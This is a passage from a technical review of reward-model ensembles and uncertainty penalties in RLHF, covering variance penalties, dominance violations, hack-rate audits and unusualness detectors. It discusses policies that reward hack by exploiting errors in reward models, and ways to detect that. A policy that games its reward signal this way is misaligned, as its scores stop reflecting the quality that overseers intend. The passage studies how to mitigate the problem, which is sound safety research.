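Reward model size looks like a weaker explanation. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization results, the cautious rules did best with the smallest reward models, and Coste and colleagues' main reward models were smaller still. But the variance penalty also gained 7 points over the mean in reinforcement learning with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. The two studies also used different penalties, and neither varied these factors one at a time, so this account remains partly a guess.

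### Cheaper ensembles

Training and running five full reward models takes a lot of compute, so two papers from 2024 tested ensembles whose members share most of their parameters. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. Each of the five ensemble members had its own matrices. Members that share nearly all their parameters tend to give similar scores, so the researchers added a term to the training objective that pushed the matrices apart.

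UP-RLHF penalizes the standard deviation of rewards across ensemble members. On Reddit summaries, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter gold model, training on the ensemble's mean still led to marked overoptimization. Adding the penalty removed it in results averaged over four seeds. The policy's learned reward fell and its gold score rose, as they should with a useful penalty. After the results of Coste and colleagues, this is the clearest support for penalizing disagreement instead of just averaging, and in both cases a gold model labelled the preferences.

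UP-RLHF also did better than ordinary training on a dialogue task with human preferences, where the policy and reward model had 7 billion parameters each. UP-RLHF used a penalized ensemble, while ordinary training used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The researchers chose a gold model with only 3 billion parameters because it had been trained on more data.

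Zhai and colleagues present calibration figures as evidence that their ensembles measure uncertainty well, but the figures are odd. They report a calibration error of 0.485 for a reward model with 72 percent accuracy, when zero is perfect and predicting a 50 percent chance for every comparison would give 0.22. A more persuasive result is that the ensemble's disagreement rose steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Without the term that pushes members apart, disagreement rose early and then levelled off, so it could not separate good responses from overoptimized ones. They acknowledge that the penalty may be too large for good responses close to the training data.

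Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, shared even more of the network between ensemble members. Their reward model had one body and three output layers, each producing its own score, and they trained the policy on the lowest score. The policy and reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Under ordinary training, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. The three-output model avoided the fall and did about as well as three separate reward models, while using less memory and one epoch of reward training instead of three.

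They chose three members, citing earlier work as having found no gain from four or five, although Coste and colleagues had in fact found a noticeable gain from the fourth. Their main comparison does not include a run using the mean of the three scores, so we cannot tell from it how much of the benefit came from taking the minimum. Because the minimum is a monotone rule, their method cannot produce a dominance violation.

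### Tests since 2025

According to *RewardUQ*, the predominant way to measure uncertainty in reward models is still the variance across an ensemble. Newer papers, though, mostly use these ensembles as a baseline that a new method beats.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, replaced the ensemble with one reward model, PURM, that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. They trained the reward models on half of their preference data and trained a separate reward model on the other half to stand in for true quality. The reward models had 8 billion parameters and the policy had 3 billion. With an ordinary reward model, true quality began to collapse after about 1,500 training steps. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models delayed the collapse slightly, and PURM delayed it to about 3,000 steps.

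The ensemble was at least as accurate as PURM, choosing the better response 80.3 percent of the time, averaged over the four parts of a standard benchmark, compared with 79.8 percent for PURM and 78.2 percent for a single model. PURM's advantage therefore came from how it penalized uncertainty or from how well the researchers tuned the penalty. They tried penalty weights of 0, 10 and 100 for PURM. With no penalty, PURM was only slightly better than an ordinary reward model, and at 100 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

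PURM's penalty is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of up to 10,000 earlier responses, so it depends on the means as well as the standard deviations. A response looks more certain when its mean is far from the others. For example, if the earlier responses all have a mean of 0 and every standard deviation is 1, a response with a mean of 0 has an overlap of 1, and one with a mean of 4 has an overlap of 0.14. A successful exploit produces an implausibly high score, so it would receive almost no penalty.

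When a response scores below most others, the same penalty can make its penalized reward fall as its score rises. For example, raising the mean from −4 to −2 increases the overlap from 0.14 to 0.61. At the weight of 10 that Sun and colleagues used, this lowers the penalized reward from about −5.4 to −8.1. Overlaps in their experiments were mostly below 0.14, so any effect there would have been milder. Still, replacing an ensemble with a full distribution does not by itself make a penalty monotone.

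In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared the variance penalty with their own single-model method on summaries and general instructions. Their method had the highest win rate in most settings, as judged by a gold model. It adjusts each response's advantage, which is the response's score minus the average score of all samples for the same prompt, including that response. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. The method shrinks each advantage toward zero, and shrinks it more when the response's internal features are more unusual.

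Ono and colleagues do not clip the reduced advantage at zero, so the reduction can reverse its sign. Suppose two responses have equally unusual features and the reduction is 0.5. If one scores 0.1 above the group average and the other 0.1 below, their advantages become −0.4 and +0.4, and training would favor the lower-scoring response. This affects only responses close to the average, where a mistake does less harm, but the variance penalty can cause the same kind of reversal, and this method outperformed that penalty.

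Experiments with larger policies have not always confirmed the early success of ensemble penalties. Dai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, in the experiments described earlier, both found that 7-billion-parameter policies did better with other methods than with penalized ensembles. Both groups were proposing a competing method, as were Sun and colleagues and Ono and colleagues, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines.

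Afrin and Shihab compared existing rules and did not promote a new one. They had a 360-million-parameter language model write 32 answers to each GSM8K problem and used five reward models or language-model judges to select one. On 120 test problems, the mean selected a correct answer 12 times, the minimum rule and an uncertainty penalty 13 times each, and the best single judge 9 times. The one-problem difference between the mean and the other two rules is too small to show which is better. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

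This test had little power, since the language model solved only 3 percent of problems per attempt. Its result does fit the best-of-n results of both 2023 studies, where using several reward models helped and the choice of rule hardly mattered. In a separate test with judges from three model families, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges made such correlated errors that averaging the judges reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would.

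*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why averaging alone can help. It proves that if a learned reward is close to the gold reward on the starting model's responses, then the gains from optimizing the learned reward carry over to the gold reward. Averaging the rewards from several training runs removes errors that differ from run to run, which brings the learned reward closer to the gold one.

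### Whether dominance violations were possible

The variance penalty can rank a response below one it dominates only if the dominating response's highest score is more than 1/(2λ) above its mean. With five members, if one score is g above the mean, the variance is at least g²/4. A five-member experiment could therefore have contained such violations only if some response's variance exceeded 1/(16λ²).

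| Five members | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance above the mean that the highest score must exceed | 1 | 5 |
| Variance at or below which violations are impossible | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Variance that evenly spaced scores must exceed | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Variance above which the highest score always exceeds the distance | 4 | 100 |

The last row covers the least favorable pattern, in which four members agree on a high score and one gives a much lower score. A response that exceeds these limits is involved in a violation only if the candidates include a dominated response that outranks it.

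Coste and colleagues report that, with clean labels, variance started low and almost tripled during reinforcement learning on the mean. With flipped labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times under the mean rule, but only about 20 percent under the variance penalty at λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore held disagreement down, but these ratios aren't enough to tell whether any response passed a variance of 6.25. An average over many responses wouldn't be enough either, since a few could be far above it.

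Violations were probably rare in the runs with flipped labels. If a quarter of labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model should predict the recorded choice only 75 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1, under the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on such labels is unlikely to make a member separate two typical responses by much more than that, whereas a violation at λ = 0.1 needs one member's score to be 5 above the average member's. Violations could still have occurred, because a policy under optimization produces responses unlike the training data and the members' arbitrary constants can add to the variance.

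At λ = 0.5, a distance of 1 is enough to make a violation possible, and that is well within the range of ordinary score gaps. Coste and colleagues used this value in best-of-n, where each prompt had up to 12,500 candidates and so many chances for an unusual pattern of scores. Their win-rate tables also list λ = 0.5 for the variance penalty in reinforcement learning, although the run whose variance they describe used 0.1. If the tables are right, violations were realistically possible in both settings.

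Sahoo and colleagues report one of the few published measurements of ensemble disagreement. Their three reward models had an average standard deviation of 1.80 to 2.09 during training, computed by dividing by k − 1. Coste and colleagues divide by k instead, which gives a response with that much disagreement a variance of 2.2 to 2.9. For three members at λ = 0.5, violations become possible above a variance of 0.5, and above 2 the highest score is always far enough from the mean for them to occur. The variance penalty could therefore have preferred a dominated response over a typical response in their experiment. At λ = 0.1, violations only become possible above a variance of 12.5, so a typical response would not have been affected.

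Sahoo and colleagues trained on the mean, so no violations occurred in their runs. They also don't describe removing arbitrary constants from the members' scores, and these constants may account for some of the disagreement. Still, the figures suggest that λ = 0.5 is not safe for reward models of current size unless someone has checked how far apart the scores are.

With a standard-deviation penalty, whether a list of scores can rank below one it dominates depends on the pattern of disagreement, not its size. At the λ of 1 that Eisenstein and colleagues used, most lists of five scores could score below a list they dominate. An exception is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), where the highest score is only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The rule of Zhai and colleagues is guaranteed not to prefer a dominated response only if its penalty coefficient is at most 0.5.

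The results of Eisenstein and colleagues therefore offer some evidence about how much violations hurt performance. Their penalty did up to 1.9 points worse than the mean in best-of-n, and violations could be part of the reason. But the minimum rule, which cannot produce a violation, did worse than the penalty in all six rows of their table. Caution in general seems to have hurt performance more than the failure of monotonicity did. The two rules also differ in other ways, so it would be fairer to compare the penalty with a monotone rule of similar strength, such as the mean minus the downside standard deviation.

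### Counting violations in stored samples

Anyone who has kept each ensemble member's scores from a best-of-n experiment could count violations without training or sampling anything. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, but searching those scores for violations would only require comparing lists of five numbers.

In best-of-n, the penalty has selected a dominated response if another candidate for the same prompt scores at least as high as the selected response under every ensemble member and higher under at least one. The share of prompts on which this happens is the most useful figure, because violations among responses that would never be selected do no harm.

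One pool of N stored responses gives this figure for every smaller n. For each response w, let L be the number of responses with a lower penalized score, and let D be the number of those that dominate w. If n responses are drawn at random from the pool, the probability that w wins while at least one response that dominates it is also present is

[C(L, n − 1) − C(L − D, n − 1)] / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Adding this up over all the responses gives the expected rate of violations at that n, leaving ties aside. With a pool of two in which the dominated response scores higher, L and D are both 1 for that response and the formula gives 1 at n = 2, as it should.

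Violations should be counted twice, once with the raw scores and once after subtracting each member's average score for the prompt. The subtraction doesn't change which responses dominate, so any difference between the counts comes from the arbitrary constants. Repeating the count at several values of λ would show where violations begin.

Reinforcement learning needs a different approach because the policy stops producing responses it has learned to avoid. A response that the penalty wrongly marked down early in training will be missing from the final samples, so low variance at the end of a run is weak evidence that no violations occurred. A researcher could save responses from several points in training, including the start, and count how many have a highest score more than 1/(2λ) above the mean.

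In experiments with a gold model, each violation can also be checked against the gold scores. A fair test compares the violations with pairs in which one response dominates by a similar margin and stays ahead after the penalty. If the gold model scores the dominating response higher about as often in both groups, the violations are errors. If it scores the dominated response higher in most violations, the members' disagreement carried information that their unanimous ranking did not.

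## When disagreement is evidence that a response is bad

Response A has scores of (0, 0, 0, 0, 4) and dominates response F, which all five members score at 0. If the scores are rival beliefs about the true reward, preferring F is a mistake, because A is at least as good whichever member is right. But a developer can also treat the scores as measurements from five similar instruments that tend to fail on the same unusual responses. A very high reading from one may then be a sign that the other four are also too high. In that case, the best estimate of A's true reward could fall as the fifth score rises, and could even be below all five scores.

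### A hypothetical audit

Suppose people examine a large sample of responses and identify the hacks, meaning responses that earned their scores by exploiting errors in the reward models. They find that 2 percent of responses with F's scores are hacks, compared with 30 percent of responses with A's scores. A hack is worth −3, and for every other response the mean score is right. The expected rewards are then

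F: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × (−3) = −0.06

A: 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × (−3) = −0.34

F is the better choice even though A dominates it. A would be better if its hack rate p were below about 22.6 percent, the rate at which 0.8 − 3.8p equals −0.06.

This doesn't conflict with the principle that nobody should prefer a stochastically dominated option, because that principle concerns beliefs about the true reward. After the audit, the developer believes A has a 70 percent chance of being worth 0.8 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −3. F is more likely than A to be worth more than −3, and A is more likely than F to be worth more than 0, so neither dominates. Comparing the scores didn't reveal this because no member scored either response near −3.

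The result depends on how bad a hack is. If a hack were worth −2, A and F would have the same expected reward, −0.04. If it were worth −1, A's would be higher, at 0.26 compared with −0.02 for F. The result also depends on how quickly the hack rate rises with the fifth score. Starting from A's scores, a small increase in the fifth score lowers the expected reward if it raises the hack rate by more than 3.7 percentage points per unit of score. Between F and A, the hack rate rises by an average of 7 points per unit.

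The same audit does not justify the ranking in the report's opening example, where all five members scored response B at −0.3. If 2 percent of responses like B are hacks, B is worth −0.354, slightly less than A, but the variance penalty at λ = 0.5 puts B ahead of A by 0.18.

### Why independent mistakes are not enough

A lone extreme score can lower the best estimate even if the members' errors are independent. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that some statistical models with heavy-tailed errors end up rejecting a source of information that conflicts with the others. Heavy-tailed means that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

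A simple model shows the effect. Suppose four members score a response at 0, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The fifth member's error has the same distribution 95 percent of the time, but the rest of the time that member is faulty and its error has a standard deviation of 10. With no other information about the true reward, the best estimates are:

| Fifth score | Chance that the fifth member is working | Best estimate of true reward |
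|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 97% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 23% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.02 |

The estimate falls once the fifth score passes about 3, so no monotone rule can reproduce it. But it falls only towards 0, the value that the other four scores support. In this model, A is still better than F, and there is no reason to value A below every member's score.

A single reward model has a similar limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* treats a measured score as the true value plus an independent error. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, selecting for higher scores first raises the expected true value, then lowers it to the average for unselected options. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential distribution's, the expected true value keeps rising. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning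 from human feedback and proves that strong optimization often eliminates the gain in true value.

In the comments on the original post, its authors say that independent errors can't make selection worse than no selection. A commenter objects that independence is implausible in the cases people worry about. A measure that works in ordinary situations may be unrelated to quality in unusual ones, or even negatively related to it.

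The audit requires that kind of dependence. A can be worse than F only if its four scores of 0 are also too high. Afrin and Shihab proved that the spread across members alone gives no information about an error the members share. A penalty for shared error therefore makes sense only if shared and individual errors tend to grow on the same responses, which could happen when a response is unlike the preference data.

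### How well disagreement predicts error

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, explicitly assumes that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the disagreement among value estimates and among annotators. This is weaker than what the audit found, because the score could be too high or too low, and a disputed response could have no error at all. Singha's method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in small grid worlds, but this result doesn't establish the assumption for language models.

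Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured how closely an ensemble's disagreement tracks its error. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and used its predictions as the true preference probabilities. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, which let them calculate each ensemble's error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that greater disagreement always came with greater error. Larger ensembles and larger models raised the correlation only modestly.

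Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model. The correlation might be higher if the members came from different pretraining runs. The test also covered existing summaries, not responses from a policy trained to optimize a reward. Disagreement could be a better warning for such a policy's responses, because more of the disputed ones would be reward hacks.

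Sahoo and colleagues say that a policy trained on an ensemble's mean quickly finds responses that fool some members but not all. They check this by correlating average disagreement during training with the gap between learned reward and accuracy. Both can change just because training continues, so the correlation can't show that the responses the members disagreed about were the bad ones. Showing that would require comparing responses from the same stage of training.

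A monotone rule such as the minimum may be enough even when one member of the ensemble is fooled, as in an example from Eisenstein and colleagues where one reward model scores an off-topic reply positively. Penalizing the high score helps only when the low scores are not low enough to reject the reply.

### What a fixed penalty assumes

The audit supports lowering a response's score by an amount estimated from data. It doesn't support subtracting an arbitrary multiple of the variance. If a hack is worth −3 and other responses are worth their mean score m, the variance penalty gives the right answer only when the hack rate is

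p = λs²/(m + 3)

For scores of (0, 0, 0, 0, x), the penalty therefore assumes these hack rates:

| Fifth score x | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 4% | 1% |
| 2.5 | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 34% | 7% |
| 7.5 | 100% | 20% |
| 10 | 160% | 32% |

At λ = 0.5, any response with a fifth score above 7.5 ranks below a response that is certain to be a hack, and no hack rate could justify that ranking. At λ = 0.1, this happens when the fifth score is above about 21. Using the penalty also means assuming that responses with unanimous scores are never hacks, although policies do find errors that every member rewards.

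A developer could choose λ to match the audit's figure for A, which gives about 0.45. But response E, with scores of (4, 4, 4, 4, 0), has the same variance, and that λ would be right for E only if about 18 percent of responses with its scores were hacks. The actual rate could be much higher or lower, because a lone low score is different evidence from a lone high score, and a single coefficient on the variance can't account for both.

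### Calibrating disagreement against quality

To estimate the hack rate, a developer needs responses whose true quality is known from a source outside the ensemble, such as human judgment or, for mathematics problems, a check of the final answer. The sample should include responses that the reward models select under strong optimization, because hacks may be rare among ordinary responses.

The developer can then fit a model, such as logistic regression, that predicts the probability of a hack from the scores. Its inputs could include the mean score and the distances from the mean to the highest and lowest scores. If the distance to the highest score doesn't help predict hacks on new prompts, the developer has no reason to penalize it.

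This takes a moderate number of labels. If the developer checks 100 responses like A and finds 30 hacks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 39 percent, which includes the threshold of 22.6 percent. About 150 responses with the same share of hacks would be enough to exclude it. Real lists of scores rarely match exactly, so the fitted model has to pool similar ones.

Existing calibration tests don't measure how well a method estimates the hack rate among optimized responses. *RewardUQ* groups predicted preference probabilities and compares each group's average prediction with how often those predictions were correct. The average gap was below 0.1 for the methods whose calibration it examined in detail. It also tests upper and lower bounds on the probabilities, but counts an error only when the actual rate falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would pass. The comparisons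 came from a fixed benchmark, and no policy had optimized against the reward models, so a method could do well on this test and still badly underestimate the hack rate among optimized responses.

The outside measure of quality can also be wrong. Random mistakes in a quality rating mostly make the estimates less precise, but a rater who makes the same errors as the ensemble will rate hacks as good responses. Afrin and Shihab also point out that noise in the quality measure affects every member's apparent error equally, so it looks like error the members share.

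Their remedy is to use two quality measures whose mistakes are independent. The developer calculates the ensemble members' errors against each measure, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors, which cancels the measures' noise on average. In a simulation, this recovered the true variance of the ensemble's error, 0.625, to within 0.002. Finding two suitable measures is harder. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned measures from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

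A guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error requires much more labelled data than a fitted estimate. Afrin and Shihab calculated a limit from 80 pairs of labelled responses, but it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

A calibrated penalty will also become outdated as the policy changes. Once disagreement lowers the reward, training favors hacks that all the members score alike. If the hack rate among responses like F rose from 2 percent to more than 11.3 percent, while the rate for A stayed the same, A would become the better choice. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit on new responses during training.

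### Detecting unusual responses separately

If hacks are common among disputed responses because those responses are unusual, a developer can measure unusualness directly. The developer can combine the members' scores with a monotone rule, then use a separate detector to lower the result for responses unlike those the detector has seen. As with coverage penalties in conservative Q-learning, a dominated response can still win, but never because a member scored the other response higher.

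The penalty that Yu and colleagues apply to best-of-n, mentioned earlier alongside lower confidence bounds, is a detector of this kind. They call it "caution" because it reverses an idea from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which rewards a system for reaching situations where its predictions are poor. Caution penalizes poor predictions instead. It works in four steps:

1. Take the first ten layers of a trained reward model and keep them fixed. For any prompt and response, they produce a list of numbers that represents the text.
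2. Sample ordinary responses from the language model and train another network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers. This requires prompts but no labels showing which responses are good.
3. For each new candidate response, calculate the squared distance between the predictor's output and the real numbers.
4. Put the reward scores and the distances on comparable scales, subtract the weighted distance from the reward, and return the candidate with the highest total.

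Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on responses to up to 5,000 GSM8K problems. The language model had 3 billion parameters, and they used one reward model, not an ensemble. They also tested the method on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and on BIG-Bench Hard, without retraining the predictor. With 512 samples per problem, the selected answers were correct this often:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Detector alone |
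|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Caution beat the reward model on all three tests, but most of the improvement came from the detector. Adding the reward model to the detector improved accuracy by less than a point on GSM8K, and cut it in half on BIG-Bench Hard at 512 samples.

The detector also did better there than picking a response at random. The reward model's accuracy never exceeded 17.3 percent with any number of samples, including one, where no selection takes place. If several reward models shared this fault, no monotone rule for combining their scores would fix it, because higher scores would still tend to go to wrong answers. A developer would have to find the fault by checking the answers, then give the scores little or no weight on such tasks.

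### What the detector responds to

Part of the improvement on GSM8K came from formatting. The prompt asked the language model to put its final number after a particular marker. Yu and colleagues report that many responses to easier problems contained the right answer but didn't follow this instruction, and that the detector helped filter them out. In one example, a long, incorrect solution without the marker ranked near the top of 1,000 responses by reward but fell to 996th with caution. A simple format check might have produced some of the same gain.

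The choice of features matters too. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's layers, the best accuracy at 512 samples was 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for caution in the same experiment. Predictors built like the reward model had about half the prediction error of simpler ones but selected correct answers slightly less often. Yu and colleagues suggest that these predictors had also become good at predicting unusual responses, which made those responses harder to detect.

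Accuracy at 512 samples was best with a detector strength of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (only the reward model) to 1 (only the detector). If strength is the detector's share of the total weight, then at 0.8 a response one standard deviation more unusual than another needs a reward four standard deviations higher to win. One passage in the paper gives the main setting as 0.2, but accuracy at 0.2 was only 72.5 percent, far below the main result.

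### Better but unusual responses

A detector this strong can also reject a response that is unusual because it is better. If a language model usually makes the same mistake on a problem, that mistake is familiar, and the detector may flag a correct method because it is rare. Eisenstein and colleagues argue more generally that a policy should move away from its starting behavior when there is good reason to expect an improvement.

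The theoretical support for caution rests on an assumption that rules out this problem. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting where the true reward depends only on features found in typical responses, and the reward model makes mistakes only about other features. Ignoring all unusual features does no harm in that setting because they can never make a response better. A new proof technique or a more helpful style of answer would violate the assumption.

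An audit can set the detector's weight in the same way as it sets a disagreement penalty. Let p be the estimated hack rate for responses at a given level of unusualness, and let v be the value that a monotone rule gives the members' scores. If a hack is worth −3, the response's estimated value is

(1 − p)v − 3p

If p doesn't depend on the scores, raising a member's score never lowers this value. High enough scores can also outweigh the deduction for an unusual response, unless p is 1. For example, a response with a hack rate of 30 percent and a v of 2 is worth 0.5, which is more than F.

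The developer can then use the audited responses to check whether disagreement helps predict hacks. If disputed responses are hacks more often than undisputed ones that the detector rates as equally unusual, the estimate of p should include disagreement, even though a higher score could then count against a response. If the hack rates are the same, disagreement adds no information to the detector's rating, and the developer can keep the scoring rule monotone.
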